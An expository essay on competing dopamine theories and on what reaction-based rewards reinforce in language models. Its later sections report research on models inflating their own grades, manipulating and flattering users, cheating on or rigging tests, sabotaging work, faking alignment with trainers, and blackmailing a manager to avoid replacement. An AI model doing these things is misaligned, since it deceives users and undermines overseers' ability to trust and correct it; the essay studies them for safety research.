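A designer who accepts the standard account can train the whole system with one number, δ, as is usual. Campbell's team found the same kind of subtraction in two other parts of the striatum, possibly with different discount factors, so the designer might also run several copies of the δ calculation, each with its own discount factor.

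### Dopamine as a signal of what caused a reward

A rival theory holds that dopamine helps animals look backward. When something important happens, such as a reward, the animal searches its memory for cues that came before it more often than chance would explain. It can then turn this backward-looking knowledge into a prediction with Bayes's rule:

p(reward | cue) = p(cue | reward) × p(reward) / p(cue)

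Suppose a light came on before each of the ten rewards an animal received in the past hour, and also came on ten other times. The probability that a light preceded a reward is 1. Multiplying that by the ratio of rewards to lights, 10/20, gives the probability that a reward follows a light, which is 0.5. In *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022) call their version of this theory ANCCR (pronounced "anchor"). In ANCCR, dopamine signals that an event is important enough for the animal to learn its cause.

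They ran eleven tests for which the two theories predict different results. In the simplest, untrained mice received drops of sugar water at random moments, 12 seconds apart on average. A prediction error should be largest for the first drops and shrink slightly as the mice come to expect sugar in that place. Instead, the dopamine response grew in every mouse and then leveled off. The mice had licked eagerly from the first drop, so the response probably didn't grow just because they were learning to like sugar.

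In another test, two cues in a row led to a reward, and the researchers suppressed the mice's dopamine neurons from the second cue until the reward arrived. Standard temporal-difference learning predicts that the mice wouldn't learn the task, but all of them did.

Later work from the same laboratory found that the time between rewards has a large effect on learning. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) taught mice that a tone signaled sugar water and varied the wait between trials.

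| Wait between trials | Average trials needed to learn | Wait × trials |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 176 | 88 minutes |
| 1 minute | 94 | 94 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 16.7 | 84 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 8.8 | 88 minutes |
| 1 hour | 3.6 | 216 minutes |

With waits of up to ten minutes between rewards, the mice learned about ten times as much from each reward when rewards were ten times rarer. With waits of an hour, learning took longer than this pattern predicted.

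Learning speed depended on the time between rewards rather than the time between tones. When only half of the tones in the one-minute schedule led to sugar, mice learned after 45 rewards instead of 94, so leaving out half the rewards didn't slow them down. Further experiments ruled out several other causes. For example, mice given six trials a day, one minute apart, learned no faster per trial than mice given fifty.

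ANCCR explains the rule because it updates its estimate of the link between cue and reward only when a reward arrives. That estimate has to cover the same stretch of time as ANCCR's record of how often cues and rewards occur, so if rewards are ten times rarer, each update has to count for ten times as much.

The spacing result mainly concerns the learning rate α, not the prediction error δ, so it is less damaging to the prediction error than it may seem. When Burke and colleagues made α proportional to the time between rewards, a temporal-difference model fitted the mice's behavior much better, though still not as well as ANCCR. They object that nothing in temporal-difference learning explains why α should change in this way. Another of their findings bears directly on δ. If a cue has gained value, leaving out the reward should produce a negative error, but dopamine began to dip only after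 about 107 missing rewards, long after it had begun to respond to the cue (about 25).

Both theories must also explain why dopamine sometimes rises gradually as an animal approaches a reward. *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales* (Floeder, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) found these ramps only when the gaps between trials were short.

Defenders of the standard account have responded with their own experiment. In *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) taught mice that odor A brought water 75 percent of the time. They then gave two groups the same amount of extra water. One group got it without warning, while the other smelled a new odor, C, before it came. In both groups, odor A now preceded only half of the water deliveries, so a simple calculation looking back from water to odor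 gives the same result for both. But mice that got the extra water without warning licked less after odor A, and their dopamine response to it fell sharply. In the other group, licking didn't change and the dopamine response fell less.

Temporal-difference learning can explain the difference if the time between trials has its own value. Suppose odor A has a value of 0.75 and the wait before it has a value of 0. Ignoring discounting, the error at odor A is 0.75. If water delivered without a cue raises the value of the wait to 0.3, the error falls to 0.45. When odor C precedes the water, most of the added value goes to odor C instead of the wait.

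This reply depends on how the model represents the wait, and one version that Qian and colleagues tried wrongly predicted a similar fall in both groups. Jeong and colleagues had complained that researchers can choose these representations so freely that the theory is hard to disprove. Qian and colleagues partly answer this by showing that neural networks trained to predict rewards developed representations similar to the best hand-designed one.

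*Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* offers a different explanation of the result. Because odors A and C both precede water, mice may come to treat them as similar. Every water delivery in the second group would then still follow a familiar kind of cue, which would protect what the mice had learned about odor A. The dispute has not yet been resolved.

A designer who prefers ANCCR would have the machine keep a record of recent events and search it whenever something important happened. The machine would also learn more from each reward when rewards were rare, which could help if it got feedback only once a day. But the theory assumes that some events, such as tasting sugar, are important from the start, so the designer would still have to choose which events count as important.

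### Errors about actions and neutral events

Dopamine may also carry prediction errors that have nothing to do with reward. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, trained mice to choose between two actions according to a sound. They found that dopamine in the tail of the striatum, its rear end, reported how far the animal's action differed from its habit:

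action error = action taken − usual tendency to take it

Suppose a mouse goes left after a certain sound 60 percent of the time. If taking an action counts as 1, going left gives an error of 1 − 0.6, or 0.4, whether or not water follows. The error strengthens the mouse's habit of going left after that sound.

An action prediction error can't replace a reward prediction error, since a mouse that learned only from action errors and started with the wrong action would become more likely to repeat it. Greenstreet and colleagues propose that reward errors help the mouse find the right action, and action errors then make it a stable habit.

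The tail of the striatum may have other roles. *Dopamine in the tail of the striatum facilitates avoidance in threat–reward conflicts* (Tsutsui-Kimura, Tian and colleagues, 2025) links dopamine there to avoiding a possible threat, a moving object that appeared while mice were seeking rewards. Campbell's team did not test the tail but suggests that it might perform the same subtraction on different inputs. If so, the learning rule would be the same throughout the striatum even though the predictions differed.

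Evidence from elsewhere in the striatum also suggests that dopamine carries several signals. *Dopamine encodes deep network teaching signals for individual learning trajectories* models dopamine in one upper region as the reward minus only the part of the prediction that comes from the current stimulus. If the stimulus predicts 0.3 and everything else adds 0.5, a reward of 1 gives an ordinary prediction error of 0.2 but a partial error of 0.7.

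Learning about neutral events is harder for the standard account to explain. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) measured dopamine in rats learning to predict neutral cues before any cue had been linked to a reward. Dopamine release tracked errors in these predictions too. With no reward to predict, every term in the usual formula for δ is 0, so δ should also be 0. A defender could reply that novelty itself is slightly rewarding, as some models assume.

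In *Dopamine errors drive excitatory and inhibitory components of backward conditioning* (Seitz, Hoang and colleagues, 2022), rats received a cue after a reward instead of before it. They learned to link the cue both with the reward and with its absence. When the researchers suppressed dopamine neurons at the moment between the reward and the cue, the rats learned neither link. The researchers conclude that dopamine helps animals learn connections between events in general, not only how valuable the events are. *The curious case of dopaminergic prediction errors and learning associative information* (Kahnt and Schoenbaum, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion from a review of research on rats and humans.

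Some defenders of the reward prediction error account accept that dopamine carries several signals but argue that each is still an error about reward. In 2024, Nathaniel Daw and colleagues proposed that different dopamine neurons compute errors for different features of the animal's situation. This explains why the neurons' responses vary, but not why dopamine responds to errors about neutral cues when there is no reward to predict.

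A designer who accepts these findings would use several error channels, such as one each for rewards, habits and a model of the world. Language models already learn from two kinds of error, because they are trained to predict text before they are trained on rewards. A habit channel would need more care, because it would also strengthen any mistake the machine made often enough.

### Wanting and predicted value

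The psychologist Kent Berridge argues that dopamine mainly makes animals want things. In his account, wanting something differs both from enjoying it and from predicting how good it will be. For example, someone with an addiction may crave a drug intensely but no longer enjoy it much.

*Big picture of phasic dopamine*, an early essay by Byrnes, cites the finding that animals that lose dopamine in the forebrain stop looking for food and eventually starve, although they still eat food placed in their mouths. If dopamine were used only for learning, animals shouldn't need it to look for food they already know about.

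The salt experiment described earlier, from Berridge's laboratory, supports a similar conclusion. The rats hadn't tasted the salt again before they approached the lever, so no new prediction error could have raised the lever's value. Berridge proposes that the body's current needs directly change how attractive a cue is.

Separate learned values for each need would explain the result equally well. There is also direct evidence that dopamine can drive learning. Dudman reports in *Dissociable contributions of phasic dopamine activity to reward and prediction* that stimulating dopamine neurons at the time of a reward can be enough to make animals start and keep seeking the reward.

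Dopamine may well drive both learning and motivation. *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning* (Hennig, Burrell and colleagues, 2026) argues that brief dopamine signals help trigger an animal's response to a cue as well as teaching it about the cue. Uchida, a leading defender of the standard account, co-wrote the paper, which supports this part of Berridge's view. The two roles may also have separate controls. Dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens can change with an animal's expectations even when the dopamine neurons fire at the same rate, so bursts of firing could drive learning while local control of release drives motivation.

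A designer could copy this by weighting learned values by current need, as Millidge and colleagues propose. Suppose a robot has learned to give a charging station a value of 1. If its need for power rises from 0.1 with a full battery to 2 with a nearly empty one, the station's weighted value also rises from 0.1 to 2, without any new learning. The designer would also have to watch for something like addiction, in which the need keeps growing even though meeting it does no good.

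### Steering by internal state

Eli Sennesh, a neuroscientist, and Maxwell Ramstead, who works on the free energy principle, object to the idea that animals maximize reward. In *An Affective-Taxis Hypothesis for Alignment and Interpretability* (2025), they complain that researchers often treat reward as a physical substance, such as juice, even though no animal tries to get as much juice as possible into its body.

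Sennesh and Ramstead start instead from taxis, movement toward or away from something by following changes in its concentration. Bacteria find food this way. They propose that early animals used taxis to move through their surroundings, and that their descendants adapted it to regulate internal states such as energy or temperature. Feeling good or bad would then indicate whether the body's condition is improving or getting worse.

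Their example is *C. elegans*, a tiny worm that, they say, doesn't learn to connect events separated in time. Some of its sensory neurons seem to report relative change:

signal ≈ rate of change of log(concentration)

Doubling the concentration of food raises its logarithm by about 0.69, whether the increase is from 1 to 2 or from 50 to 100. As with homeostatic rewards, a worm that goes around in a circle gains nothing overall, because its gains and losses cancel. Activating a worm's dopamine neurons makes it slow down, as if it had reached food, so dopamine can affect behavior without predicting distant rewards.

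Sennesh and Ramstead concede that mice and humans are more complicated, because they also learn to predict the long-run effects of their actions. They think this kind of learning evolved later, to speed up or slow down the older steering system. They also acknowledge that there is little direct evidence that vertebrate neurons signal relative change in the same way.

Byrnes replies that part of the disagreement is about how broadly to define reinforcement learning. If the term covers only the algorithms that AI researchers currently publish under that name, the brain doesn't use it. But psychologists used the term long before AI researchers did, to describe animals' tendency to repeat actions that turn out well, and the brain clearly does use reinforcement learning in that sense. Byrnes adds that if someone published a program that worked like the brain, everyone in AI would call it reinforcement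 learning.

According to Byrnes, Sennesh objects to the term "reward prediction error" because it suggests that reward is something in the environment and that animals maximize a sum of future rewards discounted at a constant rate. The first objection is mostly about words, since reward can also mean a signal computed inside the brain. The simulation that Sennesh and Ramstead propose itself has a reward function, which computes whether the animal is moving in a good direction.

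The complaint about discounting is that people and animals often switch their preference between two rewards when both are delayed by the same amount, which a learner with one constant discount factor would never do. Suppose an animal divides the size of a reward by 1 plus the delay in days. It prefers a reward of 1 today to a reward of 1.5 tomorrow, because 1.5/2 is only 0.75. But if both rewards are ten days further away, it prefers the larger one, since 1.5/12 is more than 1/11. Campbell's team suggests that many dopamine neurons with different discount factors could together produce such choices. If so, each neuron could compute a temporal-difference error even if the animal's choices didn't maximize any single discounted sum.

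A designer who followed Sennesh and Ramstead would choose which internal states matter and how urgent each one is, then build a controller that moves the machine toward whatever improves them now. Without long-range predictions, the machine would have no incentive to stockpile energy against a small risk next year. But it might also fail to cross a cold street to reach a warm house. Random movement would sometimes get it across, but reliable planning would require predicting future states, which could bring back the incentive to stockpile.

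### Which designs depend on the answer

Designs that have proved useful in machines remain useful however the dispute is settled. Training a language model with the advantage works the same way whatever dopamine does. Learning a range of outcomes, or using several discount factors, can be useful even if dopamine neurons do neither. Even if ANCCR is wrong about mice, a machine might benefit from learning more from rare rewards, and engineers can test this directly.

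Most proposals about what to reward are also unaffected, because rewards based on homeostasis, human ratings or a driver's pulse don't require any theory of dopamine. Sympathy Reward depends on whether the hypothalamus and brainstem contain the circuits that Byrnes describes, but his wider model needs signals that can train many separate predictors. His *Big picture of phasic dopamine* already proposed different dopamine signals for different parts of the brain, so evidence for several error channels would fit his model better than evidence for a single one. Byrnes has since said that the essay contains important errors, though he stands by much of its general picture.

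The dispute matters most for designs that use dopamine, or activity in the striatum, as a measure of how good something is for a person. If dopamine carries a prediction error, a familiar pleasure may produce almost no response, and a machine trained on this signal would earn more reward by surprising people than by reliably helping them. If Berridge is right, a strong response could come from a craving, and the machine could increase its reward by making people want things they don't enjoy.

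## What reaction-based rewards reinforce in generative models

A reaction-based reward can score either how accurately a model predicts a reaction or how favorable the reaction is, and the reaction can be the model's own or someone else's. Each of the four resulting rewards should reinforce different behavior in a generative model.

What training strengthens also depends on what the model already does. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyze a simplified language model that picks one output from a fixed list. In the simplest case, the model's internal score for an output, which determines the output's probability, changes at the rate

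probability of the output × (its reward − the average reward)

Suppose a chatbot can respond to a bad poem in three ways, and its reward is how pleased the poet will be. In this example, the average reward is 0.594.

| Response | Present probability | Reward | Rate of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest criticism | 70% | 0.5 | −0.066 |
| Flattery | 28% | 0.8 | **+0.058** |
| A false promise of publication | 2% | 1.0 | +0.008 |

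The false promise has the highest reward, but the score for flattery grows about seven times as fast because the model already flatters often. Shang and colleagues prove that a mediocre output can delay training in this way for an arbitrarily long time. Training may therefore never produce the behavior that a reward favors, and only experiments can show whether it does.

### Predicting its own next observation

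A language model that acts as an agent partly chooses what it will observe next. If it is rewarded for predicting that observation, it can earn more reward by learning about its surroundings or by taking actions with predictable results. The dark-room objection to accuracy rewards is that the model will take the predictable actions.

Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, tested this in July 2026. The study has 74 arms, each a training run with its own settings, and Wang registered predictions about them in advance. Most of the runs used ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks in which an agent has up to 50 steps to do something like find an object and put it away. At each step, the model also predicted three features of its next observation: where it would be, whether it would see any objects, and the state of a container. A program scored the prediction from 0 to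 1. The bonus for a step was

0.1 × (this prediction's score − the previous prediction's score)

and completing the task earned 10.

Potential-based shaping is guaranteed to leave the goal unchanged, but that guarantee does not apply to this bonus because the score depends on the model's own predictions. The bonus looked harmless because the intermediate scores cancel, as they do in potential-based shaping, so the bonuses for a whole task could add up to at most 0.1, a hundredth of the reward for success.

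All eleven runs that kept this bonus throughout training with the usual settings collapsed. In ALFWorld, the models ended up predicting with an accuracy of 1.0 but completing none of the tasks. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model improved at first, completing 34 percent of its tasks after 25 training steps, but by step 85 it completed none. It used all 50 moves every time and predicted each result correctly.

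The cause was a step in the training algorithm. After subtracting the average reward of a group of four attempts, the algorithm divides the results by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. Suppose all four attempts fail and their bonuses are 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03. The average is 0.015 and the standard deviation is about 0.011, so the four advantages are

−1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34

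Multiplying every bonus by ten also multiplies the standard deviation by ten, so the advantages stay the same. If the fourth attempt had succeeded, its reward would have been 10.03 and its advantage 1.73, while each failure would have had an advantage of about −0.58, whatever its bonus. The bonus therefore has almost no effect unless every attempt in the group fails, in which case it alone determines the advantages. As the model makes more predictable moves, it completes fewer tasks, so more groups consist entirely of failures and the pressure toward predictable moves increases.

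The real algorithm pools up to 200 values from all the steps of the four attempts, which allows more extreme results. Advantages in failed groups reached 5 to 9 in size, compared with about 0.1 without the division.

Several tests support this explanation. When the size of the bonus varied over a tenfold range, the advantages stayed at about the same scale, and every run still collapsed. A random bonus with the same variability, which the model could not influence, lowered performance but did not cause a collapse. The table shows how the 4-billion-parameter model did on 140 games after training.

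| Training | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No prediction bonus (three runs) | 41%, 43%, 49% |
| Prediction bonus (two runs) | 0%, 1% |
| Prediction bonus, ignoring groups in which every attempt failed | 41% |
| Prediction bonus, no division by the spread | 53% |
| No prediction bonus, no division by the spread | 58% |

Leaving out the division from the start prevented the collapse, but a model that had already collapsed completed no tasks during 50 further training steps without it. The last two rows also suggest that the bonus helped little even when it did no harm.

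Wang then used the same predictions without a reward, training the model directly to give the text of the correct prediction a higher probability. The model improved, but because of the extra training itself rather than because it learned to predict the world. Three runs completed 52, 58 and 69 percent of the tasks, while two placebo runs, in which Wang shuffled the correct predictions so that they no longer matched the situations, completed 68 and 81 percent. Training on random vocabulary produced 87 percent. With an 8-billion-parameter model, training on the correct predictions was also risky, since two of three runs ended with no tasks completed.

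One researcher did this study, using one family of models, one bonus design and a quarter of the usual amount of training. Most settings were run only once, and runs that did not collapse differed by up to 17 points even with identical settings, so the ranking of the successful methods is uncertain. The evidence for the collapse is much stronger, because it recurred in three sizes of model and in a simulated online shop. It did not occur with three other algorithms that never divide by the spread within a group. The study therefore shows that a particular combination of reward and algorithm is dangerous, but not that every reward for prediction is.

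A model rewarded for predicting its own reactions would have even more control over the target, because it would produce both the prediction and the reaction. For example, if it had to predict how it would rate its next answer, it could get a perfect score by giving every answer the same rating. This follows from how the reward is defined, but Wang's experiments, which were about rooms and containers, did not test it.

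### Predicting someone else's reaction

Rewarding a model for predicting a person's reaction should strengthen both its knowledge of the person and any of its habits that make the person easier to predict. Experimental evidence supports the first effect. The chatbot that Wan and colleagues rewarded for learning about its simulated users adapted to them better. Benjamin Turtel and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, rewarded a 14-billion-parameter model for accurate forecasts on questions from prediction markets. It became about as accurate as OpenAI's o1, and its stated probabilities were more reliable.

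Neither experiment gave the model much opportunity to produce the second effect, because the forecasting model could not influence the events and the simulated users had fixed traits. Wang's study makes the danger more plausible, because in a conversation the user's reply is the model's next observation. Suppose a chatbot fails to solve a user's problem in all four attempts but gets a small bonus for predicting the replies. If one attempt relied on leading questions, its bonus might be slightly higher, and dividing by the spread of the rewards would turn that difference into a strong push toward leading questions. This example is an extrapolation from household tasks to people.

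### Its own favorable evaluation

A model rewarded by its own grades can raise its reward by working better or by grading more generously. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) prove that generous grading yields more reward under simple conditions. If the model can always report the top grade of 1, and honest work earns at most r on average, reporting the top grade earns at least 1 − r more. For a model whose honest summaries deserve 0.2, the gain is 0.8.

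They tested the prediction by training two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, for 500 rounds under three arrangements. In the first, the reward was an outside score. In the second, the models also graded themselves, but the grade had no effect on the reward. In the third, their own grade was the reward.

The effect was largest for one-sentence summaries of news articles. When its own grade was the reward, Llama, the larger model, soon graded its summaries at about 0.95, while their outside score was about 0.05. Training on the outside score produced summaries that scored about 0.20 on it. The self-grades exceeded the outside score by 0.92 when they determined the reward and by 0.55 when they didn't. Some of the 0.55 gap may arise because the outside score measures word overlap with a reference summary, so even good summaries rarely score close to 1. The additional 0.37 is better evidence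 of the effect, because the two setups differed only in whether the self-grade determined the reward.

Models sometimes did the work well even when they inflated their own grades. Mistral, the smaller model, got 75 percent of its arithmetic right while overrating itself. The gap between grades and accuracy was only about 0.20 when the task was to judge whether film reviews were positive. These are small models and simple tasks, but the incentive is the same for larger models.

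A reward for confidence is a subtler kind of self-evaluation. In one of Wang's runs, the model earned more reward for reporting more confidence, and it reported full confidence almost from the start. Every attempt in a group then got the same bonus, so subtracting the group's average reward canceled the bonus and it stopped affecting training. The attempts' total rewards still differed because of successes and invalid moves. In the final test, the model completed 39 percent of its tasks, compared with an average of 44 percent without the bonus, but this difference could be due to chance.

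Developers can also measure a model's confidence from the probabilities it gives to possible next tokens, which are harder to fake than a statement of confidence. In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, Xuandong Zhao and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model for concentrating these probabilities on a few tokens. On mathematics, this worked about as well as training with known answers, and it carried over better to programming.

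Rewarding confidence can help because a model's most common answer is often right. Suppose a model answers seven questions correctly 60 percent of the time and three others correctly 30 percent of the time, usually giving the same wrong answer to each of those three. Its overall accuracy is 51 percent. If training makes it always give its most common answer, it will get all of the seven right and none of the three, for an accuracy of 70 percent. More confidence can't raise its accuracy further. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Sheikh Shafayat and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. Its accuracy rose at first, then collapsed as it learned to give answers that no longer depended on the question.

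A designer who knows the right answers can remove this incentive. Let c be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let q be the confidence the model reports. Mehul Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used the reward

c − (q − c)²

If a model's true chance of being right is p, it earns the highest average reward, p², by reporting a confidence of p. It can raise that average only by being right more often. Training with this reward made the models' confidence much more reliable without lowering their accuracy. The result shows that a reward can safely include a model's self-evaluation if something outside the model checks that evaluation.

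### Inputs that models prefer to anything else

Self-evaluation can also be about what a model likes. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026) describes a search for the inputs a model prefers most strongly. The researchers asked models to choose between pairs of options and used those choices to optimize texts and images, which they call "euphorics". The search changed the inputs but not the models' parameters, much like the search for images that excite a chosen brain region.

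The best optimized text for one version of Qwen 2.5 is a list of pleasures that includes sunlight, fresh bread and laughing friends. The optimized images look like noise to people, but models described them as kittens, smiling faces or a woman holding a baby. In contrived comparisons, models chose the optimized text over saving a human life. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #72*, models also preferred inputs about cozy afternoons to curing cancer.

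In another experiment, models repeatedly chose among several options, one of which led to a euphoric input. Allwork.Space reports that they came to choose that option most of the time. When researchers promised more euphoric inputs, models that had already received some were also more likely to comply with requests they would normally refuse.

These results show that an optimizer can push a model's stated preferences far from anything its developers intended. It is less clear what those preferences measure. The researchers note that the inputs also made the models' self-reports and the tone of their responses more positive, which suggests a common cause. But a text full of happy phrases could affect all three measures without revealing what the model would work to obtain. Optimized noise is also well known to make image-recognition systems fail. The researchers caution that the models may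 have learned to express well-being because people rated such responses highly.

These experiments suggest that if a developer rewarded a model for its own satisfaction and let it choose what to read or look at, training would strengthen its tendency to seek inputs that satisfy it. This would require changing the model's parameters over many rounds of training, which the experiments did not attempt.

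### Other people's approval

A reward for someone else's favorable reaction strengthens whatever pleases that person. Honest help often does, but when the truth is unwelcome, the two come apart. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, study this conflict with a mathematical model of polite speech. In one of their examples, someone asks an experienced baker about a cake that the baker thinks deserves one star out of five. The model gives every reply an informational value, the logarithm of the probability that the listener will infer the true rating, and a social value, the number of stars the listener will infer on average. (It also has a term for how the speaker wants to appear.) With invented numbers, the two main terms might look like this:

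| Reply | Chance the listener infers one star | Informational value | Social value | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It was terrible" | 80% | −0.22 | 1.2 | 0.98 |
| "It wasn't amazing" | 25% | −1.39 | 2.5 | **1.11** |
| "It was amazing" | 1% | **−4.61** | **4.8** | 0.19 |

A speaker who values only information says "terrible". One who gives informational and social value equal weight chooses the tactful middle reply, as people in the original study tended to do when they wanted to be both informative and kind. A predicted-reaction reward includes only social value, so it favors "amazing".

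Studies of ratings suggest that this conflict is common. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found that people and reward models sometimes rated well-written sycophantic answers, which agreed with the user's mistake, above correct ones. Raters can also approve of a wrong answer because they can't tell that it is wrong. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024), people had a few minutes to judge a model's answers. Training on approval made the model more persuasive but no better at the tasks. People accepted its wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points for reading comprehension and 18 for programming.

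Rewarding a model based on users' reactions also gives it an incentive to treat users differently according to what each will reward. Suppose 2 percent of users score a manipulative reply 1, the rest score it 0.1, and everyone scores an honest reply 0.5. Manipulating everyone would earn an average of 0.118, much less than honesty. But a model that could recognize the 2 percent and manipulate only them would earn 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.5 = 0.51. The overall gain over honesty is tiny, but with those users manipulation earns twice as much.

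In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained chatbots on feedback from simulated users in settings such as therapy and travel booking, and found that the models learned to manipulate users. Even when only 2 percent of the users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving well with the rest. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often missed the change. Adding safety training or using another model to filter out harmful conversations sometimes helped, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. Language models played all the users, so the study doesn't show how often training on real users' feedback would produce manipulation.

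On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. It began to withdraw the update three days later because the model flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought that this and other changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Tests before release and a trial with a small number of users had looked good, although some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off. The episode shows that users can like each response well enough while the overall result is bad for them, but it can't show how much the ratings contributed, because several things changed at once.

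In a 2025 study by Myra Cheng and colleagues, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, eleven leading models endorsed users' actions 50 percent more often than people did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, those who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make up with the other person. They also rated the sycophantic responses as better and trusted the model more. A developer who used those ratings as a reward would reinforce the sycophancy that made participants less willing to reconcile.

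The reward is only one source of sycophancy. Murthy and colleagues fitted the model of polite speech to eight combinations of starting model, feedback data and training method. The starting model and its initial training data seemed to affect the balance between truth and kindness more than the feedback did. The largest changes came in the first quarter of training.

Developers can also reduce sycophancy. *Under Pressure* (2026) cites earlier evidence that instructions alone rarely remove it, but further training works better. In *Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2023), Jerry Wei and colleagues reduced it by training models on examples in which the truth of a statement did not depend on the user's opinion. For GPT-5, OpenAI scored responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training. According to the company's 2025 system card, the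 main GPT-5 model scored 0.052 on its test for sycophancy, compared with 0.145 for a recent GPT-4o. Because GPT-5 was trained on a similar score, the test partly measures success at the training target. Still, a reward that distinguishes agreement from quality can reduce some of the sycophancy that rewarding approval reinforces.

### Whether a reward changes a model's character

Some researchers argue that rewarding a response also changes the character a model plays. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that language models learn to simulate many characters when they are first trained to predict text, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, rewarding a response makes it more likely that the Assistant is the sort of character who would give it, so the model also picks up that character's other habits.

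Bayes's rule gives a rough idea of how this might work. Suppose a model starts with a 99 percent probability that the Assistant is conscientious and a 1 percent probability that it is a cheat. In a programming task, a conscientious character would rig the tests 5 percent of the time and a cheat 90 percent of the time. If training rewards one case of rigging, the probability that the Assistant is a cheat rises to about 15 percent, and a second rewarded case raises it to about 77 percent. But if the instructions allow rigging the tests, a conscientious character might also do it 90 percent of the time. Rewarding it would then be no evidence about the character, and the probability would stay at 1 percent.

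In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues used examples, not rewards, to train GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave malicious or extreme answers to selected questions unrelated to code about 20 percent of the time, including the opinion that AI should enslave humans. The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code to teach a computer security class.

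Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found similar effects with rewards. Models that learned to cheat on programming tasks also became more likely to sabotage work, cooperate with malicious people and pretend to share their trainers' aims, as Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026) describe in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*. Telling the models during training that cheating was acceptable prevented these other behaviors, even though the models still learned to cheat. Both studies show that narrow training can have broad effects, which depend on what the behavior means in context. The results fit the idea that training selects a character, although the model could instead have learned a general tendency toward harm without representing a character.

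Even a reward without an obvious meaning may do more than strengthen an action. In *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* (2026), Han, Chalmers and Izmailov trained language models to navigate mazes in which some emoji brought rewards and others penalties. They chose emoji with little emotional meaning, such as a ruler and a card index, and the results held when they swapped them. They compared the models' internal activity before rewarded and penalized moves. The pattern for penalties resembled those for negative emotions and for failure. Adding this pattern to a model's activity, called steering, made the model less confident and its descriptions of itself more negative. Steering had the same effects in a model that had never seen the maze, so the training had used an existing representation of how well things were going.

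### Emotion concepts in Claude

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for similar representations of particular emotions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They listed 171 words for emotions, such as "happy" and "desperate", and had the model write short stories about characters who felt each one. They recorded the model's internal activity as it processed the stories, averaged it for each emotion and subtracted the average across all emotions. This gave a characteristic pattern, or vector, for each word.

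These vectors affected the model's choices. The researchers asked it to choose between pairs of 64 activities and computed an Elo rating, as used in chess, for each activity. Steering with the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average. On the usual Elo scale, that would raise its chance of being chosen over an equally rated activity from 50% to about 77%. The "hostile" vector lowered ratings by 303 points.

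Steering with the vectors also changed how often the model misbehaved. In one test, an early version of the model learned that a company was about to replace it and that the manager responsible was having an affair. It used blackmail in 22 percent of such scenarios, and in 72 percent when the researchers steered it with the "desperate" vector. In programming tasks with impossible requirements, the same vector raised the cheating rate from 5 to 70 percent. The "calm" vector lowered both rates. Anthropic says the released version rarely blackmails anyone.

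Without steering, the "desperate" vector grew more active each time the model failed a programming test, was most active when the model considered cheating, and subsided once the cheat passed the test. With steering, the model sometimes cheated while its written reasoning stayed calm and methodical. Rewarding calm language would not necessarily reduce the activity that leads to cheating, and Anthropic warns that such training could teach a model to hide that activity.

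The study connects reward and character only indirectly. The vectors came from the first stage of training, on text, and later training changed when they became active. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, it increased the activity of "broody", "gloomy" and "reflective" and reduced that of "enthusiastic" and "exasperated". So later training can change the emotional tone of the character a model plays. But the researchers did not compare different rewards, and steering a finished model is not the same as rewarding it. They also found that the vectors mostly represent the emotion relevant to the current passage, such as that of a character in a story, rather than a lasting mood of the model's own.

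*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) questions the comparison with human emotions. In people, the same emotion can involve quite different brain activity at different times, whereas Claude has one consistent pattern for each emotion. Human emotions also reorganize attention, motivation and the speed of decisions, and the paper finds no equivalent in Claude. These differences don't change the finding that Claude's patterns affect its behavior, which is what matters for predicting the effects of a reward.

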